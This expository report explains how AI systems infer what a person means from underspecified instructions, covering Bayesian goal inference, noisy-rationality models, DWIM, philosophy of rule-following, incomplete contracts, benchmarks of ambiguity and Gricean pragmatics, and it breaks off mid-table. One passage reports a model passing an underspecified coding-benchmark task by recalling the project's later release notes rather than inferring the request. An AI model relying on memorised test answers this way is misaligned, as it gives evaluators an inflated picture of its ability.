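# Interpreting Human Instructions: How a Learning System Can Infer What Its Teacher Means

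## The problem of working out what an instruction means

Interpreting an instruction means using what a person said, and the circumstances in which they said it, to work out what they wanted done. An AI system that takes instructions in ordinary language has to do this, often knowing far less about the person than a colleague would. The person who gives the task is the teacher, and the system that must interpret and carry out the task is the learner. A teacher may give the task as an instruction, an example, feedback on earlier attempts or a written objective.

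Suppose a manager uses an AI agent that can read and change the manager's calendar and send e-mail in the manager's name. The manager types, "Move my Friday meeting with Sam to next week." The manager has a goal in mind, but the agent has only these nine words, the calendar and the mailbox to work from. It has to identify the meeting, choose a new day and hour, and send Sam a message. The instruction gives no hour, and if the manager is meeting two people called Sam that Friday, it doesn't specify which meeting to move. The agent has to settle these points because it can only move a particular meeting to a particular day and time.

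### What "what the teacher means" can refer to

Suppose the manager has two such meetings, a short check-in with Sam Lee and a long budget review with Samira Ortiz, whom some colleagues also call Sam. Suppose also that the manager was thinking of the check-in. Even then, "what the manager meant" can refer to at least four things that call for different actions.

Suppose a manager asks an assistant to move Friday's meeting to next week. Taken literally, the request allows any time next week, including 3 a.m. on Sunday. The manager's immediate intention was to move the check-in with Lee to a working hour when both are free. The purpose was to clear enough of Friday to finish a report, and moving the budget review would have done that better. The manager has also missed the announcement that Lee leaves the company on Friday, and if better informed would want to keep the check-in where it is.

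Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an AI system could align with. An agent aligned with instructions does what a person tells it to do, one aligned with expressed intentions does what the person intends, and one aligned with informed preferences does what the person would want if rational and informed. The other three, which extend beyond any single request, are the preferences a person's behaviour reveals, the person's objective interests, and moral values. Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers against extremely literal obedience, which the story of King Midas warns against, and supports closing the "instruction-intention gap". He thinks more is needed, because an intention can be irrational, misinformed or harmful. To correct for that, a learner has to filter the preferences a person actually shows,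 so it no longer works from observation alone.

The intended goal is what the teacher wanted done, which may differ from what the words state. It is closest to what Gabriel calls expressed intention. The literal words are evidence of this goal, and so is the purpose behind the instruction when the learner can guess it. Whether a learner should ever set an instruction aside because of what it has inferred is a separate question, about obedience.

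Not everyone accepts that intent is a coherent target. One problem is that intentions are incomplete. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that they belong to larger plans, which people leave partial and fill in later. The manager may never have thought about which day next week would do, in which case the learner can only infer a range of answers the manager would accept. Sceptics in the AI safety debate go further. They argue that people and institutions want conflicting things, so a learner that settled every gap in the way its teacher would endorse on reflection would need a model of all the teacher's values. Aiming at intent would then amount to aiming at values. Defenders reply that they only mean following a specific instruction as the person intended it when giving it.

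According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of those things but not the proper target of alignment. Aiming for the narrower notion of intent seems adequate for a request to move a meeting, but it works less well as instructions get broader. It helps little with Gabriel's example of an agent told to "do what is best for everyone", because the intention there refers directly to values.

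### The inference in one formula

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, puts the learner's task in one line:

P(goal | words, context) ∝ P(words | goal, context) × P(goal | context)

The left side is the probability that the teacher has a particular goal, given the words and the context. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the learner computes the product on the right for every candidate goal and then scales the results to add up to one.

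P(words | goal, context) is the probability that a teacher with that goal, in that situation, would have said those words. This is the teacher model, the learner's assumption about how a teacher with a given goal would speak or act. P(goal | context) is the prior, the probability of the goal in that situation before the teacher said anything.

In the example, the budget review is long and the manager has postponed it before, so context alone might give it a prior of 0.7, against 0.3 for the check-in. But the manager nearly always writes "Samira" for Ortiz. Say that a manager who wanted the check-in moved would type "Sam" with probability 0.6, and one who wanted the budget review moved would do so with probability 0.1. The products are 0.18 for the check-in and 0.07 for the review. After scaling, the check-in has a probability of 72%. The choice of name has overturned the prior. (The probability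 of any exact sentence is tiny, but only the ratio between goals matters, here six to one.)

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant built on this formula. In one test scene, a person lays three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The person doesn't say how many, so the assistant has to infer the number. Its prior treats all goals as equally probable, so the inference depends on the teacher model. That model assumes that the person first plans what both parties will do, then puts only a few notable steps of the plan into words to keep the request short. A language model estimates how probable the actual sentence is for any given selection of steps.

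The person's actions count as evidence alongside the sentence. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) likewise computes the probability of each goal from an instruction and actions together. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that an assistant that treated its own inactivity so far as evidence about the plan could conclude that the person's goal needs no help. They therefore update the assistant's beliefs on the person's actions but not on its own.

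Three difficulties affect different parts of this calculation. One is ambiguity, which occurs when an instruction's words allow two or more distinct readings, as "Sam" does. The teacher model then assigns the same words a fairly high probability under more than one goal, so the answer depends on the prior and on small details of phrasing.

Unshared context is harder to see in the formula, which has a single term for context even though the teacher and the learner each have their own. The manager may know about a trip from Monday to Wednesday that isn't on the calendar, and not specify a day because Thursday or Friday seems obvious. The instruction is then underspecified for the agent, meaning it omits information needed to identify the intended goal.

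The teacher can also make a mistake. If the check-in is really on Thursday but the manager typed "Friday", a teacher model that doesn't allow for mistakes gives those words a probability of zero under the true goal. The learner then rules out the right answer, however high its prior probability was.

### Rewards, policies and noisy choices

Much of the research behind this formula comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Researchers represent a goal by a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. For the manager's request, a slot next week when both people are free might score 2, a slot that cuts into lunch 1, and an unmoved meeting 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy, a rule for what an agent does in each situation. Inverse reinforcement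 learning starts from behaviour and infers the reward function that the behaviour is assumed to pursue. In a 2000 definition that Gabriel quotes, Ng and Russell described it as extracting a reward function "given observed optimal behaviour".

The word "optimal" asks a lot of human beings, who misjudge, mistype and lose patience. The usual repair is to assume that the teacher is noisily rational, choosing better options more often than worse ones but not always:

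P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

Here exp is the exponential function, and β, which is zero or larger, sets how reliably the teacher picks the better option. When two options differ in value by d, the teacher picks the better one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d)).

Suppose the manager chooses between a Tuesday slot worth 2 and a Thursday slot worth 1, so d is 1. When β is 0, the manager picks each slot half the time. The manager picks Tuesday 73% of the time when β is 1, and 95% of the time when β is 3. As β grows, the probability of picking Thursday approaches zero.

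A learner does the same calculation in reverse, inferring preferences from choices. Suppose it considers the manager equally likely to prefer Tuesday or Thursday by one point, and then sees the manager choose Tuesday. It should now assign a 73% probability to the manager preferring Tuesday if it assumes a β of 1, or 95% if it assumes a β of 3. So β also determines how much a learner infers from its teacher's choices, and a learner that overestimates β will mistake accidental choices for preferences. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) showed by theory and experiment that overestimating β is particularly harmful to the inference, and that estimating β from the teacher's behaviour avoids the harm.

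Papers differ on whether a higher β means a more or less optimal teacher. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) divides by β, so a value near zero describes a nearly perfect teacher. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) multiplies by β. This report uses the second convention, so a higher β always means a teacher closer to optimal.

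The choice rule describes picking among options, so applying it to an instruction requires a set of options and a reward for each. Jeon and colleagues ask, "What is the reward of the sentence, 'Do not go over the water'?" They take the options to be the sentences the teacher could have used, link each sentence to the robot movements that fit it, and score the sentence by the average reward of those movements. A teacher whose reward function penalises getting wet will probably choose the sentence about water, since the movements that fit it score well on average. Applying the choice rule to these scores gives P(words | goal), the teacher model used in the formula.

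The same method applies to behaviour that nobody intended as a message. A person who switches a robot off could have done nothing, so the robot can infer that whatever it was about to do had a lower reward than stopping. Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for the exponential form. If we know only that a teacher's choices fall, on average, within some margin of the best available, the exponential rule makes the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin gives a lower β.

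*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the rule as the usual model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Standard practice sets β to one fixed number for all feedback, but the paper varies it with how reliable each judgement is likely to be.

Even a well-chosen single number for noise has limits. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that the choice rule describes an inability to choose the best option and does not model learning, so modelling a teacher who is still finding out what they like requires something more. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that the field should abandon "naive rational choice models" altogether. Even a perfectly accurate choice rule would not be enough on its own, because behaviour does not determine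 the goal behind it without further assumptions.

### Early statements of the problem

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the classic warning about this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who nearly drowns because his enchanted broom keeps carrying water, and added a factory owner who programs a bottle plant for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell. Wiener traced such disasters to incomplete communication between two parties "essentially foreign to each other". When a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene, he warned, its users need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want and not just "a colorful imitation of it".

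Warren Teitelman, a programmer at the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, built software that handled a much smaller version of the problem. *Toward a Programming Laboratory* (Teitelman, 1970) described a package called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", which repaired errors in programs written in Lisp. It corrected PRETTYPRNT to PRETTYPRINT, and it changed a misplaced 9 to a closing bracket on the assumption that the user had meant to press shift. If its confidence in a correction was above a level that the user set, DWIM made the correction and carried on. If its confidence was below a second, lower level, it asked the user and waited for a reply. In between, it announced the change, paused for about a second and went ahead.

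DWIM already had both factors of the formula in rough form. The prior was a list of functions the user often called, and the teacher model was the closeness of the spelling. By the time of *Automated programmering* (Teitelman, 1972), the teacher model also varied from person to person. Fast typists swap letters more often than people who hunt for each key, so DWIM was more cautious about assuming a swap with slow typists. Critics joked that DWIM really stood for "Do What Teitelman Means", because it fitted only its author's typing errors.

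The DWIM chapter of the Interlisp-D Reference Manual explains that DWIM acted only after an error had stopped the program, so a wrong guess usually left the user with little more work than the repair they would have had to make anyway. A correction could set off something destructive before the user could interrupt, but according to the manual this had not yet happened. By contrast, an agent that guesses wrong and e-mails the wrong Sam has done harm that is harder to repair. DWIM also corrected only mistakes that another Lisp programmer could fix without knowing what the program was for. It worked out which words the user had meant to type but did not try to infer the user's purpose. Teitelman identified representing "the intent behind a user request" as the next problem to attack, hoping that users could then be less specific and the software could take more initiative.

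## Why instructions leave the intended goal open

DWIM could correct a misspelt function name without knowing what the program was for, because a misspelling usually has only one plausible correction. A request to get something done, however, rarely has only one plausible goal. Several twentieth-century philosophers explained why any wording, however careful, and any finite set of examples will fit more than one goal.

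### Rules that fit the same evidence

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines that someone asks him to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person protests, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether the person must have thought of excluding dice when giving the order. The person may not have thought about dice at all, but would have ruled out gambling if asked, and in that sense did mean to exclude it. So even a learner that could read the teacher's mind at the moment of speaking might not find out what the teacher meant.

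Later in the book, a pupil learns to continue number series and passes tests on numbers up to 1000. Told to keep adding 2 past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012, and thinks he is doing the same as before. All his exercises fit "add 2", but they also fit "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000 ...". Showing him the old examples again doesn't help, because he agrees with all of them.

In 1982, the philosopher Saul Kripke turned this into a general challenge, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out. Imagine a person who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Their past sums fit both addition and "quaddition", an operation that matches addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If the person meant quaddition by "plus" all along, the right answer to 68 + 57 is 5. Appealing to a general rule for adding doesn't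 settle which one they meant, because a sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule too. Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what anyone means, a conclusion Kripke himself called "insane and intolerable". Even if the sceptic is wrong, the learner still has a problem, because the teacher may have a definite goal and the learner's evidence may still fit several others.

Nelson Goodman had made a similar point about prediction. He defined "grue" to cover things that are green before some chosen time and blue afterwards. Until that time, every emerald observed supports "emeralds are grue" and "emeralds are green" equally. Goodman thought we prefer "green" because of our habits in using words. W. V. Quine showed that the same problem arises with single words. A linguist who hears a stranger say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past may translate it as "rabbit", but "undetached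 part of a rabbit" fits too, and pointing at more rabbits won't rule out either translation.

### A case small enough to count

The same thing happens with ordinary tasks, and in a small enough case we can count the goals that remain. Suppose the manager wants the agent to file certain e-mails in a folder, and only three yes/no features could matter: whether the sender is a client, whether there is an attachment, and whether the sender marked the message urgent. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of message. A sorting rule specifies whether to file each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

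The manager now sorts four messages, each of a different kind, as examples. Each correct label halves the number of rules that fit, from 256 to 128, 64, 32 and then 16. The table shows the four examples and two of the 16 remaining rules. Under the client rule, the agent files everything from clients. Under the matching rule, it files a message that has an attachment and is urgent, or has no attachment and isn't urgent.

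| From a client | Attachment | Urgent | Manager's example | Client rule | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | File | File | File |
| Yes | No | No | File | File | File |
| No | Yes | No | Leave | Leave | Leave |
| No | No | Yes | Leave | Leave | Leave |
| Yes | Yes | No | None | File | Leave |
| Yes | No | Yes | None | File | Leave |
| No | Yes | Yes | None | Leave | File |
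| No | No | No | None | Leave | File |

The two rules agree on every example and disagree on every other kind of message. Most people would guess the client rule, but the examples alone don't favor it. For each of the four remaining kinds, eight of the 16 rules that fit the examples have the agent file the message and eight have the agent leave it. A learner that began by treating all 256 rules as equally probable would therefore still see a 50% chance that a message of any unseen kind should be filed. It could be sure of getting all eight kinds right only by seeing an example of each.

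Bayes' rule explains why. As long as the manager labels whatever messages come in, each of the 16 rules gives the observed labels the same probability, so only the prior can make one rule more probable than another. If the learner starts out thinking the client rule is 100 times as probable as each of the others, then after the four examples the client rule has a probability of 100/115, or 87%. A learner that started with the same preference for the matching rule would be 87% sure of that rule after the same examples.

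With ten features instead of three there are 1,024 kinds of message, and the number of possible rules has 309 digits.

An instruction can narrow down the possible rules much better than examples can. "File everything from clients" selects one rule out of 256 in four words, but only for the features the manager had in mind. If some messages turn out to be forgeries that imitate a real sender, a manager who had decided how to handle all eight kinds of genuine message would still have eight kinds of forged message to decide on, and 256 rules would again be possible.

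### Why longer instructions still have gaps

An instruction can still be incomplete after its writer adds more detail. Lawyers and economists have long experience of this with contracts, which are instructions that people have good reason to make complete. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) apply that experience to AI systems. They start from the complete contingent contract, an ideal agreement that specifies what the hired party receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Almost all real contracts fall short of this ideal. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither side intends it to require delivery if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

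People leave some contingencies out of contracts because they don't foresee them. They leave out others because working out and drafting the terms would take more effort than it seems worth, or because no court could check whether the contingency had occurred. They may also leave a term open deliberately, which can be sensible if both sides expect to know more later and can then renegotiate or let a court supply the term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think most of these reasons also apply to the reward functions that designers write for AI systems. They call errors in those functions "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

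Adding detail to an instruction can even do harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a result from the economists Holmström and Milgrom about jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the work. Paying schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores rewards learning that matters, but it draws effort away from creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may produce better teaching. Similarly, specifying the easily stated part of a goal more precisely can worsen an AI system's performance on the rest.

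Incomplete contracts can work because courts and custom supply terms that the parties didn't write down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a standard example from AI safety, a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. The robot learned the job in an empty room, and one day there is a vase in its path. Its reward function doesn't cover vases, so it knocks the vase over. A person paid per box, under a contract that doesn't mention vases either, would walk round it because the contract has an implied term that penalises breaking the client's things. Both parties know that such terms exist when they sign, so the client doesn't have to think of vases and the carrier can work out what to do when one appears.

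Fear of being fired can make a carrier careful only if the carrier knows what the client would object to. A robot lacks that knowledge as well as the fear, and a designer can't simply install a list of implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the boxes might hold medical equipment that trauma patients need at once, in which case nobody would care about the vase, or that the vase might be sacred to those same patients. They think that writing down all of a community's norms is as hopeless as writing a complete contract, and that a learner would instead need some way to consult those norms as cases arise.

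### An early test with two possible goals

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) tested how people and language models choose when the evidence fits two goals. Their benchmark, AmbiBench, has six tasks. In each one, the learner must answer X or Y according to a single feature of a sentence: whether its subject is human, whether it is set indoors, whether it mentions a religious leader, whether the pronoun is "he" or "she", whether it contains a proper noun, or whether it contains a negation. The features come in pairs, and every sentence varies in both features of a pair. If a sentence about a researcher in a museum is labeled X and one about a bear in a meadow is labeled Y, the label could depend on the human subject or on the indoor setting.

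In one experiment, people and models saw two such examples with an instruction that either named the feature or left it out. When the instruction named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. Two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. Both were very large and trained on human feedback. All the other models did badly, including smaller ones with the same kind of training and models of similar size without it.

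Another experiment gave no instruction and showed up to 20 labelled examples, one after another. text-davinci-002 did better than the human participants, although Tamkin and colleagues warn that people may have grown tired or distracted over 20 sentences. All the models fell well short of an ideal learner that gets every answer right as soon as the examples make clear which feature determines the label.

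The team suspected that feedback training had helped because it happened to include ambiguous tasks. To check, they took a large model without such training and trained it further on just 272 examples from four of the tasks. On the two tasks it had not seen, it caught up with the best feedback-trained model. Training on similar but unambiguous examples, in which only one of the two features varied, produced no improvement.

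Models have improved so much since 2022 that the model scores are mainly of historical interest, but one result about people still matters. When the instruction didn't name the feature, people scored about 50% on most tasks, no better than guessing. On the negation task they scored 100%, even though the two examples fitted the proper noun just as well. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people find negation especially noticeable and that the models didn't share this bias. In Bayesian terms, the participants had the same strong prior, which happened to match the intended feature. That prior would presumably have misled them if the teacher had meant the proper noun.

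### How well models guess what a prompt omits

Real requests leave many points open. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied prompts, the standing instructions that software developers write to tell a language model how to behave in a product. For each of three jobs (giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code), they collected 20 plausible requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather or keeping an explanation under 500 words. They then wrote prompts that stated ten of the 20 and checked whether the model's answers still met the other ten.

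Models often met unstated requirements. In 41.1% of cases, a model met one at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, which many users want and which developers have probably trained into the models. It was only 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply to some inputs and not to others. These include the weather warning and a reminder about visas, and they are the kind of contingency that contracts also tend to miss.

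Developers are not good at judging which requirements they need to state. Models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts even when those requirements were left out, so much of what developers write down is unnecessary. Few of those requirements were conditional, although models most need help with conditional ones. Yang and colleagues calculate how hard it is to find a missing requirement by reading a model's answers. If a requirement applies to a fifth of inputs and the model breaks it half the time, one answer in ten shows the problem. The chance of missing it in N answers is 0.9ᴺ, so a developer has to read 29 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This assumes that the developer recognises the fault when it appears, and the check has to be repeated whenever the prompt or the model changes.

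A requirement needs stating even when a model already guesses it correctly, because the guess may not hold when the prompt or the model changes. How well a model met a given requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the requirement was unstated. Some of the variation for stated requirements came from conflicts between them, and with the conflicting ones removed, the standard deviation across prompts was 0.8% for stated requirements and more than 7% for unstated ones. When OpenAI replaced the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with the August version, product descriptions became 48% less likely to be easy to skim, unless the prompt asked for it. Across all the updates studied, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones.

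Writing everything down did not solve the problem either. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3, a smaller model from Meta. Sometimes the requirements conflicted. For instance, asking for an explanation of how the code handles errors made it less likely that a beginner could follow the result. In other cases, the model neglected something in a long list without any obvious conflict. A program that searched for the best subset of requirements to state raised the average by 3.8% and cut prompt length by more than 40%, partly by leaving out what the model would do anyway.

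Newer models should lose track of long lists less often, but even a more skilled model can't satisfy two requirements that really conflict. The prompt has to indicate which one matters more, and the teacher may leave that out too. The 41.1% figure measures how often models do what some reasonable developer might want, because the team kept any requirement that at least one of three annotators thought important. A particular developer's wishes could be easier or harder to guess. On two further jobs, health advice and lesson planning, the figure was only 25.1%.

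### Underspecified tasks in a coding benchmark

The harm done by unstated requirements is easy to see when hidden tests enforce them. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, an AI agent must change the code of a real open-source project in response to a bug report or feature request, and tests it can't see determine whether it has succeeded. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 of these tasks, with three people reviewing each. At least one of the three judged the description seriously underspecified in 38.3% of tasks, and the tests liable to reject valid solutions in 61.1%. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks in all, but acknowledged that the screening was probably overzealous because a single objection was enough to remove a task.

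In one discarded task, a user noticed that a function ignored one of its settings and asked whether they were missing something. An agent could reasonably make the setting work, but the hidden test required a warning that the setting was obsolete, in the exact wording the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't read.

The 500 tasks that OpenAI kept became SWE-bench Verified, a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported on 138 of them that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently. Despite the earlier screening, 59.4% of these had serious flaws. In 18.8% of the 138, the tests checked for functions that the description did not mention, and in 35.5% they required one particular way of writing a solution.

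By then some models were passing such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a new parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. It relied on this knowledge of the developers' later work instead of inferring what the request meant, and a high score on an underspecified task can come from that kind of knowledge.

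OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the new tasks were broken, and underspecified descriptions were one of the four main causes. The reviewers treated an omission as reasonable ambiguity if an agent could settle the question by studying nearby code and the project's conventions. They called a task underspecified only when it depended on requirements that nobody could reasonably have inferred. The project's conventions supply terms that the request left out, much as custom does for contracts.

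### Why people manage with vague instructions

People follow vague instructions successfully every day. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that linguists regard underspecification as a normal feature of human language. Wittgenstein saw nothing wrong with telling someone to "stand roughly there" with a wave of the hand, and he wrote that a signpost sometimes leaves room for doubt and sometimes doesn't. In his view, people who follow a rule don't usually choose among interpretations of it, because training and custom have made one way of going on seem obvious to them. He adds in *Philosophical Investigations* that communication requires people to agree in their judgements as well as in their definitions.

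This explains well why people succeed, and it is compatible with everything above. Two people who both find the client rule far more natural than the matching rule will understand each other after four examples because they started with much the same prior, which they did not get from the examples. People also use pragmatic inference, working out what a speaker meant from what they chose to say and what they could have said instead, but that too depends on shared expectations about how people talk.

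Everyday success therefore shows that people share strong priors, but not whether a particular learner has them. A language model learns from so much human writing that it would be surprising if it had picked up none of these priors, and its good guesses about format suggest that it has picked up many. But it guesses much worse about requirements that apply only in special circumstances. Its guesses can also change with a software update, unlike a colleague's idea of a good product description.

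People have the same difficulty when they lack the background. The developers who screened SWE-bench were experienced programmers, and OpenAI gave them time to get to know each project, but they still found many descriptions too vague to work from. Most of those descriptions had presumably been clear enough to the software's maintainers.

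## How context fills in what an instruction leaves unsaid

People who write bug reports count on what the maintainers already know, and leave out whatever they expect them to work out.

### Implicature and common ground

In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice described how listeners work out what a speaker leaves unsaid. His cooperative principle holds that people in a conversation normally try to say what its purpose requires at that point. They give as much information as the listener needs and no more, avoid saying what they believe is false, stay relevant and try to be clear. A listener who assumes this can infer things the speaker implies but doesn't state, which Grice called implicatures.

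Suppose a cook tells a helper, "Some of the apples are ripe." The sentence is true even if every apple is ripe. But if the cook knew they were all ripe, saying "all" would have been just as easy and more useful, so the helper concludes that some are not. This conclusion is only a good guess, because the cook can add "in fact, all of them are" without contradiction.

Requests depend on the same reasoning. Stanford SOIL's *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework*, a chapter of an online textbook, begins with the question "Can you pass the salt?" The speaker almost certainly knows the listener can, so the question would be pointless if taken literally. The listener therefore takes it as a request and passes the salt. *TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks, finds that task descriptions follow Grice's rule about quantity. Their writers omit requirements they expect any reader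 to infer, much as customers don't ask for features they take for granted.

How much a speaker can safely leave out depends on common ground, the psychologist Herbert Clark's term for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people in a conversation share and believe they share. *Situated Instruction Following* (Min, Puig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who says, "Can you bring me a cup?" If the speaker is putting on rubber gloves at the kitchen sink, they probably want the dirty cup from the living room, but if they are at the bathroom sink, they probably want a clean one.

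As people talk, they add to their common ground, a process Clark called grounding. He and Edward Schaefer argued in 1989 that a remark becomes part of the common ground only when the listener has given enough evidence of understanding and accepting it. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies this process in pairs who arrange puzzle pieces. One partner asks which red piece the other means, hears a description of its stripes, then says "Done" and asks what comes next. The partners need to understand each other only well enough for the task at hand.

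### The Rational Speech Acts model

In 2012, Michael Frank and Noah Goodman expressed Grice's reasoning mathematically. Their Rational Speech Acts model describes a listener who reasons about a speaker, who in turn reasons about a simpler listener. The standard example has three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker wants to pick out one of them and can use only one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

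The simpler listener, called the literal listener, knows only which words are true of which objects. On hearing "blue", this listener gives the blue square and the blue circle a probability of 1/2 each. "Square" also leaves two objects at 1/2 each, while "circle" and "green" each identify a single object.

The speaker prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the right object. Stanford SOIL models this preference with the noisily rational choice rule:

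P(word | object) ∝ exp(β × (log P_literal(object | word) − cost))

The cost is the effort of saying the word, and β has the same role as before, although the chapter calls it α. If all words have the same cost and β is 1, the exponential and the logarithm cancel. The speaker then chooses each word in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would assign to the intended object. For the blue circle, "blue" scores 1/2 and "circle" scores 1. Dividing by their total of 3/2 gives probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3.

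| Object the speaker means | "blue" | "square" | "circle" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Green square | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The pragmatic listener hears "blue" and applies Bayes' rule to the first column. If all three objects were equally probable beforehand, the results are:

P(blue square | "blue") = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6

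P(blue circle | "blue") = (1/3) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.4

"Blue" is equally true of both objects, but the square is now the better guess because a speaker who meant the circle would usually have said "circle". A more reliable speaker makes this inference stronger, and the square's probability rises to 89% when β is 4. The prior can also make the circle the better guess. If the circle was twice as probable as the square before the speaker said "blue", its probability afterward is 57% when β is 1.

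The same steps can be used to calculate how sure the helper should be that not all the apples are ripe. Suppose it is equally likely that all the apples are ripe or that only some are, and that the cook can say "some" or "all". A cook who knows only some are ripe has to say "some". A cook who knows all are ripe says "some" with probability 1/3. A helper who hears "some" should therefore be 75% sure that not all the apples are ripe.

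Frank and Goodman tested the model online with 745 people. Some chose a word for an object, and others bet on which object a speaker meant. A third group bet on what a speaker meant by a word they didn't know, and these bets measured the prior. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the second group's bets. In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, Goodman and Frank describe extensions that also infer the speaker's aims and use of words, and can account for exaggeration, irony and metaphor. Similar reasoning applies to a teacher who picks demonstrations to be informative, and to a designer who writes a reward function with particular situations in mind.

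### Reading words and actions together

If we treat a person's words and actions as independent once the goal is fixed, counting both as evidence adds one factor to the formula:

P(goal | words, actions) ∝ P(words | goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

In the cup example, suppose the speaker is equally likely to want a cup for washing up or for drinking, and would use the same words for both. Suppose also that someone would put on rubber gloves with probability 0.3 if they were about to wash up and 0.01 if they wanted a drink. Seeing the speaker in rubber gloves then raises the probability of washing up from 50% to 97%.

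The assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built, which worked out how many forks and knives to fetch, does this calculation at every step. For each possible goal, it uses its joint plan to estimate how much effort each of the person's possible moves would take, and the noisily rational rule turns those estimates into probabilities. After updating its beliefs, the assistant takes the action that requires the least effort on average across the goals that are still possible. In one puzzle, a person asks it to unlock a red door when there are two, and it chooses the one that leads to both of the gems the person might want.

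Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the assistant on 30 puzzles in which a person wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors that need keys of the same colour. The assistant gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used both the person's words and actions, 0.55 with words only and 0.31 with actions only. A perfect score was impossible because some puzzles don't contain enough information to identify the goal. A hundred human participants averaged 0.67, and the assistant's goal judgements correlated at 0.93 with theirs. In 25 household tasks, the assistant scored 0.63 with both words and actions, 0.37 with words only and 0.25 with actions only.

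Inferring the goal also let the assistant correct incomplete requests. In one puzzle, a person asked for a red key but needed two to reach the gem, so the assistant fetched both. Plans that followed the words literally took about one and a half times as long.

These results come from favourable conditions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed the puzzles around such cues, and the simulated person who received the help planned the way the assistant assumes people do. The assistant also can't ask questions, and it considers every possible goal in turn, a method the team expects to stop working once there are many goals.

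A learner can also be trained to infer what an instruction leaves unsaid. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, propose a method called FISER. In their example, a person who has been putting books into a box says, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" FISER first predicts what the person wants from the robot, such as a particular book. It then uses this prediction in place of the vague request to choose the robot's actions.

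Wan and colleagues tested the method on HandMeThat, a text-based benchmark set in a household. Level 1 requests are unambiguous. At Level 2, the person's earlier actions settle what they mean. Level 3 also requires reasoning about the person's choice of words. For example, if the only coat in the room is on the sofa with several other things, someone who wanted the coat wouldn't need to add "from the sofa". Level 4 requests remain ambiguous whatever the robot does, so it needs a good prior. The table shows the percentage success rates of a small neural network that Wan and colleagues trained from scratch and of GPT-4 Turbo with a detailed prompt.

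| Level | People | Small network | Small network with FISER | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo with FISER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
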